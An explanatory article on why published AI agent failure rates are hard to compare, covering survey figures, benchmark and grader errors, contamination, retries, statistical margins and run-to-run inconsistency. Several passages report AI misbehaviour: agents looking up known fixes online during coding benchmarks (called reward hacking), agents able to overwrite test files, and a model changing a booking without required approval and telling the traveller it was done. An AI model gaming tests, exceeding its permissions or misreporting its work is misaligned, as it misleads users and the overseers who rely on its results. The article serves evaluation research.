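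The forecast still has more than a year to run. Checking it will require a count of the projects companies started and the projects they cancelled. Surveys of whether a company has abandoned any project can't provide that count. If 100 companies ran ten projects each and half the companies cancelled one, only 5% of the projects would have been cancelled.

A 40% cancellation rate would also not be unusually high for AI, since the average organisation in S&P Global's survey scrapped 46% of its proofs of concept. Cancellations can also rise while companies expand their use of agents, because companies that run more trials have more to drop. ITPro describes companies as cutting some AI projects rather than abandoning AI, since many are trying to move agents from trials into production, where the projects face ordinary scrutiny of their value.

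### MIT's 95%

In July 2025, Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that only 5% of organisations had deployed generative AI at scale and earned a significant financial return, despite total spending of $30 billion to $40 billion. This is the most quoted failure figure. According to 李 (2026) in *做出来容易上线难*, an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, the group reached it by reviewing more than 300 AI projects, conducting interviews at 52 organisations and surveying 153 executives.

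The other 95% were organisations without a large return, but the figure was soon applied to pilots and then to all AI projects. Fortune (2025) reported that 95% of generative AI pilots at large companies were failing, and said the news had set off a sell-off in technology shares. Data Science & Engineering Experts' *95% of Enterprise AI Projects Fail. The 5% Do This*, published on a consultancy's website, gives 95% as the failure rate of enterprise AI.

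The MIT group's own figures give a failure rate for pilots that is lower than 95%. About 60% of organisations had considered AI tools built for a particular task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into production, so a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded in reaching production. The 95% includes the 80% of organisations that never ran a pilot and so had no pilot that could fail.

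The 5% figure is also imprecise. Two of the 52 organisations interviewed would be about 4%, and three would be about 6%, so the figure must be an approximation or refer to some other group. Even if the 52 had been a random sample, three successes would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 16%.

A lack of measurable profit can have many causes other than AI errors. Employees may not use the tool, the time it saves may not show up in the accounts, or the company may have checked too early. The report also covers generative AI in general, not only agents, and its data predate GPT-5. Results were much more favourable in Applause's 2026 survey, which asked only whether projects had reached full production; 40% of respondents said that more than half of theirs had.

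## Why can the published figures rarely be compared?

Published failure rates for AI agents often count different things, and errors in the tests can shift them by several percentage points or even by tens of points. The first problem is easy to see in Fiddler AI's *AI Agent Failure Rate*, an article from a company that sells software for monitoring AI. According to its headline, 70% to 95% of agents fail in production. The article relies mainly on three results:

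| Result | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 14.41% success, or about 86% failure | Tasks that an agent built on GPT-4 completed | Tasks in WebArena, a benchmark that uses test copies of websites |
| About 70% failure | Tasks that agents didn't complete | Common office tasks in a Carnegie Mellon University study, apparently TheAgentCompany |
| 95% failure | Organisations without a large financial return from generative AI | All organisations in the MIT study, including those that never ran a pilot |

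None of these figures is a failure rate for agents in production. Two come from tests in simulated settings, and the MIT figure counts organisations, although Fiddler AI describes it as a share of pilots. People failed about 22% of the WebArena tasks, but Fiddler AI mentions this only in the body of the article, not in the headline.

Even two figures with the same unit may not be comparable, because benchmarks contain errors. Some make agents look worse than they are, and others make them look better.

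### Wrong answer keys

A benchmark's designers can record the wrong answer as correct or write ambiguous instructions. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found errors of this kind in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues based their reliability scores on the other 26. They found that accuracy was much higher on those 26 tasks than on the full set, and that safety and predictability were better for almost every agent. Calibration improved the most.

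Suppose an agent solves all 50 tasks and states 95% confidence each time. If the answer key is wrong for ten of them, the agent's measured accuracy is 80%, so it looks overconfident by 15 points when it was underconfident by 5. Its outcome consistency is unaffected, because a task failed on every run scores 1, the same as a task passed on every run. That may be why Rabanser and colleagues found no dependable improvement in consistency.

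Wrong answer keys can also make progress look slower. If a fifth of the tasks reject every correct answer, an agent whose true failure rate falls from 40% to 10% will have a measured rate that falls from 52% to 28%. The benchmark shows failures falling by less than half when they actually fell by three quarters.

SWE-bench Pro, which asks agents to change real software projects and runs hidden tests on the result, has the same problem as τ-bench. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher, who made the final decisions, judged 200 to be broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken.

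Many of the faults make agents fail unfairly. Some tests require details of the code that are not in the instructions, and some instructions leave out a requirement or point towards the wrong behaviour. But other tests check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. OpenAI has now withdrawn its earlier advice that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro from SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 tasks with its own problems.

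Removing faulty tasks can change scores a great deal without changing which agent comes first. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing flagged tasks raised average scores on all five agent benchmarks, by about 13 points in the largest case. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), dropping 104 inconsistent tasks out of 750 raised every model's pass^3 by about six points and left their order the same. A benchmark with errors may therefore still be useful for choosing between agents, even if the failure rates it produces are wrong.

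Faults in the test itself can be a worse problem in benchmarks without agents. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts reviewed 152 failures on three sets of physics questions and attributed 148 to the benchmark or its grader.

### Faulty graders

An agent that does nothing passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed only 35%. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that in the tasks the do-nothing agent passes, the customer wants something the rules forbid, so the correct outcome is an unchanged database. For example, an agent that never replied to the economy passenger's refund request would pass because it would leave her booking unchanged, as the rules require.

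Zhu and colleagues compiled a checklist for agent benchmarks and applied it to ten popular ones. Seven had graders that could give the wrong verdict, and seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the relevant skill or fail despite having it. The errors they measured vary widely:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (freelance software jobs) | Agents can overwrite the test files | 100% without solving a single task |
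| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Tests vary the input values but not their shape or layout in memory | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (websites) | Loose text matching and a language-model grader that nobody had validated | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (tasks in the Chrome browser) | Live websites changed after release, breaking 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

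The OSWorld fault is especially troublesome for comparisons over time. An agent could do the same work a year later and score lower because the websites had changed.

Later audits found errors large enough to change which agent came first. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a grader that checked the state left by the reference solution, so it passed agents that hadn't done the work. Of 4,320 attempts, 1,244 passed only because of this fault. Correcting it raises the overall failure rate from about 6% to 35%. It lowers some agents' scores by 24 points and others' by up to 34, so DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash loses first place to Qwen3.7-Plus. Both models' leads over the runner-up were small enough to be due to chance.

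In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined two carefully maintained leaderboards, including one that Princeton University runs. On the airline benchmark tasks that use a database, a general-purpose agent scored 13 points lower than one built for the benchmark. The general-purpose agent often ended conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grader, so the software graded only about half of its attempts and recorded the rest as failures.

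### Computers that run the tests

A coding agent can score higher if it runs its code on a more powerful computer. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic tested the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six limits on computing resources, with the same scaffold and tasks. The model's success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than when the benchmark's recommended amounts were strictly enforced.

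The extra resources mainly prevented crashes until they reached about three times the recommended amounts. The share of attempts that failed because of the computer fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the success rate didn't change significantly, since most of those attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, crashes fell by only 1.6 points, but the success rate rose by almost 4 points because the agent was now using methods that a smaller machine couldn't handle.

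On one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, the memory limit can affect which AI model ranks higher. Some AI models start by installing a large collection of data-science software, which uses up the memory on a small machine before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of any lead of less than 3 points unless the test setups are known to match. It has also noticed that scores vary with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when the servers are busy, but it hasn't measured this variation.

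Technical problems can also change the number of tasks a score covers. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for two of its models because of infrastructure problems. A score of 70% on 477 tasks could be anywhere from 67% to 71% on the full set, depending on the results of the 23 missing tasks.

### Conversations that look successful

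Some graders check whether an agent called the right tools or said it had finished, rather than whether it did the job. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a traveller who asks for a quiet hotel room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* uses a test environment called ThinkingBox for its 507 business tasks. ThinkingBox starts each attempt with a fresh copy of the company's records and compares the records at the end with the correct ones. The order of the agent's actions usually doesn't matter. A grader that required one order would fail an agent for checking the support ticket before the booking, even if both ended up correct.

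The researchers also worked out how many failures a weaker grader would have missed. Of 121,680 attempts by 12 models, 79,853 (about 66%) failed. In 81% of those failures, the agent had changed something in the records and ended the conversation normally. If the grader had treated all such attempts as successes, the measured failure rate would have been about 13%. If it had also required the last tool call to return no error, the rate would have been about 21%.

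An agent can also fail by doing something it shouldn't. In Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them*, a traveller wants to switch from a suite to a cheaper room, which requires a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, the model Qwen3.8-27B changed the booking without approval, refunded the difference and told the traveller that the change was complete. Across all the failures in the study, 43% included a change the agent shouldn't have made, and 25% lacked a required change.

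### Code that passes tests but isn't good enough

An expert may send back work that passes automatic tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the two standards on SWE-bench Verified. A pull request (PR) is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it means accepting it. METR asked four maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 pull requests by AI agents, without telling them who or what had written the code.

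Reviewers don't always agree, so METR also gave them the original human solutions, all of which the projects had accepted. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% acceptance would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the agents' scores from reviewers were still about 24 percentage points lower than their scores from the automatic grader, and roughly half of the code that passed the tests would not have been merged.

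Some of the rejected code was merely untidy or didn't follow the project's conventions, but some of it broke other parts of the program or didn't solve the problem. An earlier METR study had similar results, but it covered only one model and 18 tasks, and METR's own staff reviewed the code.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a pull request after a review, so these results don't mean that the agents couldn't write acceptable code. The newest model in the study also dates from 2025.

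The reviewers' acceptance rate also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score. If that difference is real, the benchmark overstates how fast agents have improved. But the standard error is 5.5 points, so chance could explain it. When only models that led the field at release are counted, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR treats this as weak evidence.

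### Answers in training data and online

A model may already have seen a benchmark's answers during training, a problem known as contamination. This is one reason OpenAI no longer trusts SWE-bench Verified, and why it built its second ExploitBench test from recent software flaws. Models did much worse on that test, though the newer flaws may have been harder to exploit.

Agents can also find the answers while they work. The benchmark SWE-bench Pro uses software problems that people have already solved, so the solutions are often public. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an investigation at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, in which an AI auditor read 731 attempts at these problems by Claude Opus 4.8. The auditor concluded that in 63% of the successful attempts the agent had retrieved the known fix, usually from the web and sometimes from the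 project's stored history.

Cursor then removed the history and blocked almost all internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix and succeeded in about 55% of all its attempts, but its score fell by only 14 points, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer.

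This may help to explain how, in OpenAI's audit, the best models pass 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro although about 30% of its tasks are broken. Even if they pass every sound task, they must also pass at least a third of the broken ones to reach that score. Some of these passes come from tests that check too little. But an agent that finds the original fix can also meet requirements that the instructions never mention.

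Newer models gained more from looking up answers, which distorts comparisons over time. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, the failure rates at the highest effort setting were:

| Model | Normal access | Without history and with restricted internet |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.8% | 18.0% |

The newer model's failure rate was 15 points lower with normal access but only 6 points lower under the restrictions, so about 60% of the apparent progress disappeared. Some of that difference may not be cheating, because blocking the internet may also have removed legitimate help such as documentation. OpenAI's models generally had smaller gaps than the newest Claude models. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history from their test environments.

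### Retries and spending

The same attempts can produce very different failure rates, depending on how success is counted. In Microsoft's tests, GPT-5.4 made 20 attempts at each of 507 tasks and failed 35% of the individual attempts. It failed 9% of the tasks if one success in 20 is enough, and 75% if all 20 attempts must succeed.

Even pass^20 can have two values for the same model. Microsoft reports 25.25% for GPT-5.4, the share of tasks that the model passed all 20 times. *One Success Isn't Reliability* reports 30.62% because it raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes in 20 attempts then counts as 0.36 of a pass instead of zero. The researchers chose this method because it separates weak models better, but they acknowledge that it is biased.

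A model's score also depends on how much work it is allowed to do on each task. In Jain's results, raising Opus 4.8 from its lowest effort setting to its highest cut its failure rate on SWE-bench Multilingual from 20.5% to 8.8%. Under the restrictions on history and internet access, the same change cut it only from 25.6% to 18.0%, so part of the benefit of extra effort seems to have come from finding existing answers more often.

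Which model is the better buy depends on what the customer needs. Microsoft estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol cost $0.127 per successful attempt and GPT-6 Astra $0.291. But when Microsoft divided the total cost by the number of tasks each model passed all 20 times, Sol cost $9.76 per task and Astra $7.45. A customer with a strict limit on spending per attempt would do better with Sol, even though Astra is cheaper for work that has to succeed every time.

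### How precise is a 50-task benchmark?

Even with perfect tasks and a perfect grader, a small benchmark gives only a rough failure rate. If its tasks are like a random sample of some kind of work and the agent attempts each task once, the margin of error can be calculated as it is for a survey. With 50 tasks, the margin is about 14 percentage points for an agent that succeeds half the time and 11 points for one that succeeds 80% of the time. Reducing the margin to 3 points at a 50% success rate would take nearly 1,100 tasks.

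Running each task many times may seem an easier solution, but it removes only part of the uncertainty. With r runs per task, the formula becomes:

margin = 1.96 × √((V + W/r) / n)

V is the variance in success rates between tasks, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs reduce only W's contribution to the margin of error. The two refund agents that are right 80% of the time are the extreme cases. W is zero for the fixed agent, so its margin is still 11 points after 20 runs of each of the 50 tasks. V is zero for the random agent, and the same number of runs reduces its margin to 2.5 points.

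Real agents fall between these extremes, as the standard errors in *One Success Isn't Reliability* make it possible to calculate:

| Test | Total attempts | Margin for GPT-6 Astra | Margin for Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 1 run each | 50 | 13.7 points | 13.7 points |
| 50 tasks, 20 runs each | 1,000 | 12.7 points | 9.7 points |
| 1,000 tasks, 1 run each | 1,000 | 3.1 points | 3.1 points |
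| 507 tasks, 1 run each | 507 | 4.3 points | 4.3 points |
| 507 tasks, 20 runs each | 10,140 | 4.0 points | 3.0 points |

GPT-6 Astra tends to pass or fail the same tasks each time, so making 20 times as many attempts at the 507 tasks cut the margin of error by only 0.3 points. A tester learns much more about its failure rate from one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks than from 20 attempts at each of 50 tasks. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) found a similar pattern in coding tests, where differences between tasks explained 65% to 73% of the variation in scores, differences between graders explained 11% to 24%, and repetition explained almost none.

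Repeated runs are still necessary for measuring consistency. They also help show whether one agent does better than another on these particular tasks, because V doesn't matter for that comparison. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified and found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. A reported improvement of 2 or 3 points could therefore be due to chance, even with the same tasks and the same grader.

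This affects how much we can conclude from the Princeton University results. On the 26 τ-bench tasks, the failure rate fell by 19 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5. If each model had run once on a separate sample of 26 tasks, the margin of error on that difference would be about 24 points. The true margin is probably smaller, because both models attempted the same tasks several times. Still, the result is much better evidence about those 26 tasks than about airline requests in general. On GAIA, which has 165 questions, the failure rate fell by 30 points, and the margin calculated the same way is only about 10 points.

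### What a comparable series requires

Comparing figures first requires a fixed set of tasks. If the designers find errors, they should publish the corrected set as a new version and keep its results separate from the old ones, as Princeton University does with its original and corrected τ-bench scores. The tasks and their answers also have to stay out of agents' reach, which is difficult if the tasks come from public projects. A private set is safer, but outsiders can't check it for errors.

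The grader needs a version number too. *Benchmark Factory* found that replacing the grading language model with one from another family moved all the scores up or down but left the agents in the same order. Regrading old attempts with a new grader can change the order, though. Liu describes a correct, publicly announced fix that reordered a leaderboard. Liu also describes a fault in which the software misread four files and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without an error message.

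Without version numbers, readers may not know which result to use. Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on the ThinkingBox tasks is 37.91% in Microsoft's first article but 32.09% in the main results of *One Success Isn't Reliability*. In the same paper, a chart of failure rates by type of business still matches the higher figure. A newer model that scored 35% could look better or worse than Opus 4.6, depending on which figure it was compared with.

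Published results should also specify the scaffold and the budget, including memory, time, effort setting, internet access and number of retries. Changing the scaffold can change the score as much as changing the model. Scores should come from several runs of each task and include a margin of error. Zhu and colleagues also recommend reporting simple baselines. If τ-bench had included the agent that does nothing, readers would have known that 35% was a poor result.

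Finally, testers should run old models again alongside new ones. If an old model's score changes, something in the test, such as a website or the grader, has probably changed. Princeton University's *Key Findings* recommends repeating tests at regular intervals because a working agent can get worse without anyone noticing. Testers can rerun an old model only while its developer still offers it, so they can't always fill a gap in the series later.

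The failure rate reported for one company's driverless cars is easier to interpret. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's driverless taxis had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to the company's own analysis of more than 270 million miles. The failure is an injury crash, the denominator is miles driven, and the baseline is human driving. An airline could measure its refund agent the same way by counting wrong decisions per 1,000 requests and comparing that rate with the rate for clerks who handle similar requests.

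## Why might a more capable model still be inconsistent?

A model becomes more capable when it solves more tasks at least some of the time, so it can improve and still be inconsistent on the tasks it solves only sometimes. Some of this variation comes from the computers that run the model, and some from how developers train it. On simple questions, though, the best current models give nearly the same result every time. Some of their remaining errors on these questions are random, while others recur consistently and can depend on small details of the question.

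### Randomness at temperature zero

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for each possible next token and then picking one. When the temperature setting is above zero, it picks partly at random. Identical requests often get different replies even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token and so should give the same reply each time.

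For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Thinking Machines sent a large Qwen3 model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The company got 80 different replies, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

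The variation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result:

(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the server adds numbers. A user's reply can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on batch size, and all 1,000 replies were identical. The new calculations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26.

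A tiny rounding error matters only when two tokens are almost equally probable. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for which "know" was more probable than "have" on one setup, by 49.75% to 43.91%, but "have" was more probable on another, by 46.65% to 46.64%.

Researchers tested four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of graphics chips and batch sizes. With ordinary 16-bit numbers, one reasoning model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the setups. The standard deviation fell to zero with more precise 32-bit numbers. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is less than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point.

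Rounding does not necessarily affect capable models more. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the variation in token probabilities and found it similar across models. The variation was significant for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. However, a model that reasons for thousands of tokens before it answers has more chances to encounter a near-tie between tokens.

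### How one different word changes the outcome

A single changed word can lead an agent to act differently. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B twice at temperature zero on a task that involved adding a method to Django, a framework for building websites. The model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. Then in one run it planned to search for a particular piece of code, and in the other it planned to check the source code more generally.

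In the first run, the agent searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched the whole directory, learned more about how the code was organised, put the method in the right place and passed. An early difference can keep growing because the model predicts each token from text that includes its own earlier tokens and the output of every tool.

Setting the temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness in choosing tokens, made runs diverge later but didn't reduce the spread in their scores for any of the models. For DeepSWE, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding, the median position of the first difference between runs moved from the 5th token to the 56th. In one scaffold, DeepSWE also solved fewer tasks at temperature zero, 20.4% instead of 31.4%.

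A fully deterministic agent would help testers, who could reproduce any failure exactly. It would help an airline's customers less, because two people rarely phrase a refund request in the same words, and determinism guarantees the same output only for the same input. If the agent got a request wrong once, it would also get it wrong on every retry.

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that differences between runs matter only when they involve properties relevant to the process. For example, an agent can word a refund refusal differently each time, as long as it always leaves the booking unchanged.

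### More ways to attempt a task

Princeton University's *Key Findings* page says that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. For example, a weak model might have only one way to find a company's revenue, while a stronger one could search the web, open a spreadsheet or write a program, and each method can go wrong in different ways.

Rabanser and colleagues observed that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models may vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task, but they didn't test this. Their results on two benchmarks give the explanation some support. GPT-5.2 on τ-bench and GPT-5.5 on GAIA had similar accuracy, at 60% and 63%, but outcome consistency was 0.79 on τ-bench, where few actions make sense, and 0.60 on GAIA, which is more open-ended.

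There are also reasons to doubt that having more ways to do a task makes a model less consistent. A small model can look consistent because it keeps failing the same tasks, regardless of how many methods it can use. An agent that varies its methods will still succeed every time if all of them work. And reasoning models, which have more room to explore alternatives, were generally more reliable overall than similar models without reasoning.

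Results across GAIA's difficulty levels don't establish why a more capable model might still be inconsistent. As tasks got harder, consistency usually rose or fell steadily, depending on the model. It wasn't usually lowest on medium tasks, as one might expect if agents passed the easy tasks every time and failed the hard ones every time. For most models, costs became less predictable on harder tasks, and Gemini and many Claude models took more actions on them.

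A proper test would compare large and small models on tasks they solve equally often. If the explanation is right, the larger models should take more varied routes and fail mainly on certain ones. Without such a test, we know that size alone didn't guarantee consistency, but not whether size reduces it.

### The same mistake or a different one each time

An archer whose arrows all land to the left of the target has a different problem from one whose arrows scatter around it. Statisticians call the first kind of error bias and the second variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply the distinction to language models. They sample a model's answers to the same question many times, then calculate:

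error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

For a task that an agent either passes or fails, let p be the chance that it passes. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the squared-error version of the formula gives:

error = 1 − p

bias² = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

The two refund agents that are right 80% of the time have the same error but opposite kinds of it:

| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
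|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 80% accurate | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Random, 80% accurate | 20% | 4% | 16% | 80% |
| Random, 95% accurate | 5% | 0.25% | 4.75% | 95% |

When the random agent's accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, its variance falls by more than two thirds, so its results differ less from run to run. But its error-incoherence rises from 80% to 95%, because its bias falls even faster. A model can therefore become more "incoherent" by this measure even as its results become more consistent across runs.

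Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included multiple-choice science questions, AI safety questions and coding problems from SWE-bench. For SWE-bench, they applied the squared-error formula to the individual tests that each piece of code has to pass.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning or the number of actions in every setting. Lower success rates alone wouldn't explain this for the coding tasks, because error-incoherence on a single pass-or-fail test equals the probability of passing, p, which falls as tasks get harder. To control for difficulty, the researchers also divided the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, though accuracy was about the same in both.

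Longer reasoning may not be the cause. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suspect that a larger budget gives a model more chances to backtrack and correct itself, whereas an attempt that happens to run long may have gone wrong.

As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became more systematic. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, although that trend was noisy. Overall error fell at every level of difficulty, and fell fastest on the hardest questions.

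As expected, averaging answers from OpenAI's o4-mini reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, up to 32, while bias stayed the same. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is often impractical for agents because their actions can't always be undone.

### Criticism of the "hot mess" study

Much of the criticism of *The Hot Mess of AI* concerns the word "incoherence". In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that a broken model which gives the same answer to every question would count as extremely coherent. The researchers agree in the comments, and accept that "coherence" caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. They also concede that some of their writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligent AI. The paper's conference abstract uses "incoherence", which the current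 version replaces with "error-incoherence".

RobertM also objects to how the researchers present their results on model size, since coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most experiments. The researchers reply that two of their three comparisons show a robust link between greater intelligence and more incoherent errors. But one of those two is a survey in which people ranked the intelligence and coherence of AI models, humans, animals and organisations, and the other used models trained to imitate a simple mathematical procedure. Only the third, the Qwen3 comparison, tested working language models, and its results were mixed.

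Even a clear rise in error-incoherence on hard questions could reflect improvement. If a model goes from never solving a task to solving it 40% of the time, its error-incoherence on that task rises from 0% to 40%. It has become less consistent only because it no longer fails every time.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* questions the link between longer attempts and inconsistency. A short argument may justify only one or two options in a multiple-choice question, while a long one can make a plausible case for more. Longer attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the question format, regardless of the model. This objection applies less clearly to the coding tasks, which don't offer a list of options.

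Another post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the measure combines problems that need different fixes. A refund agent might read the insurance rule at the start of a long conversation and fail to apply it at the end. It might never ask whether the customer has insurance. Or it might have all the relevant information and still make the wrong decision.

To tell these apart, the post suggests that testers repeat the rule just before the decision, separately prompt the agent to gather more information, and see which failures each change removes. Its author expects lost information to explain most of the incoherence in long runs, but hasn't run the experiment.

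### What training rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt many tasks and making successful behaviour more likely. In coding, for example, an attempt might earn a reward of 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't. The model's average reward is then its average success rate, or pass@1, and the model gets no extra reward for being consistent.

Training of this kind can still make a model more consistent. Suppose a model solves a task on half of its attempts. Its pass@4 is 94%, but its pass^4 is only 6%. If training raises its success rate to 90%, its pass@4 rises to nearly 100% and its pass^4 to 66%.

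However, a reward for average success doesn't distinguish between dependable and erratic ways to reach the same average. Take two tasks that a model solves half of the time:

| Result of training | Average success rate | Average pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| One task rises to 100%, the other stays at 50% | 75% | 53% |
| Both tasks rise to 75% | 75% | 32% |

Both results earn the same reward, although the first gives users one task that they can rely on completely.

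A developer could encourage repeated success directly by running a task k times and rewarding the model only if every attempt succeeds. If p is the chance of success on each independent attempt, the average reward would be p^k, and a small increase in p would raise it by about k × p^(k−1) times that increase. With four attempts, raising the success rate by one percentage point would add about 2.9 points to the average reward if the rate started at 90%, but only about 0.03 points if it started at 20%. The model would become more dependable on tasks it had nearly mastered but learn very little from difficult ones, so a developer would probably have to combine this reward with one for individual successes.

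A reward can also encourage honest confidence. If a model states a confidence of c, from 0 to 1, and then succeeds with probability p, its average squared error is:

(c − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first part depends on c, and it is smallest when c equals p. If a developer subtracts this error from the reward, the model's average reward is therefore highest when it states its true chance of success. An ordinary reward for success does not depend on the confidence the model states.

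Rabanser and colleagues suspect that developers have already trained for calibration and safety, because those improved more than consistency and discrimination, but this evidence is only indirect.

DeepSWE provides a more direct test of reinforcement learning, because its developers trained it from Qwen3-32B. Using the scaffold from that training, Bjarnason and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B solved 23.9% of SWE-bench Verified tasks per attempt and DeepSWE solved 34.4%. But DeepSWE was far from consistent. It solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% all five times.

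The gain in average success rate from training also depended on the temperature. At a temperature of zero, DeepSWE solved 19.2% of the tasks in that scaffold, while Qwen3-32B solved 22.3%.

Rounding can interfere with training as well. The software that generates a model's attempts and the software that updates the model often calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. In a mathematics experiment by Thinking Machines, training collapsed partway through without a correction for this mismatch. Training ran smoothly with the correction, or when the two calculations matched exactly.

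### How consistent are the best models on simple questions?

In November 2026, Google researchers tested 18 recent models on questions that most people find easy (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). They wrote 136 groups of four similar questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They ran each question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four questions in a group four times.

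The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right but averaged only 86% on the 16-answer standard. The table shows those five and GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model:

| Model | Single try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | Mixed results in four tries | All 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 0.4% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 2.6% | 86.9% |
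| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 2.3% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 3.1% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 3.2% | 80.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 24.5% | 25.6% |

Mixed results, where a model succeeds at least once but not every time, are the difference between the previous two columns.

Kelly and colleagues found that random variation and steady failures each account for roughly half of the 16-answer score's shortfall from 100%, on average across the 18 models. Four of the five best models had more questions with mixed results across four tries than questions they failed all four times. The exception is GPT-6.2 Astra, whose errors are nearly all on questions it fails every time. Even a perfectly repeatable model would lose points, because each group contains four different questions. If it always failed the same 3% of questions,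 scattered at random, it would pass only 89% of the groups.

The failures are often narrow. When one of the top 12 models failed within a group, it usually failed just one of the four questions and got the other three right on all six runs. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which accounted for 78 of the group's 89 wrong answers. Deterministic software wouldn't fix an error like this, because the error already recurs on the same question and mostly disappears when a detail changes.

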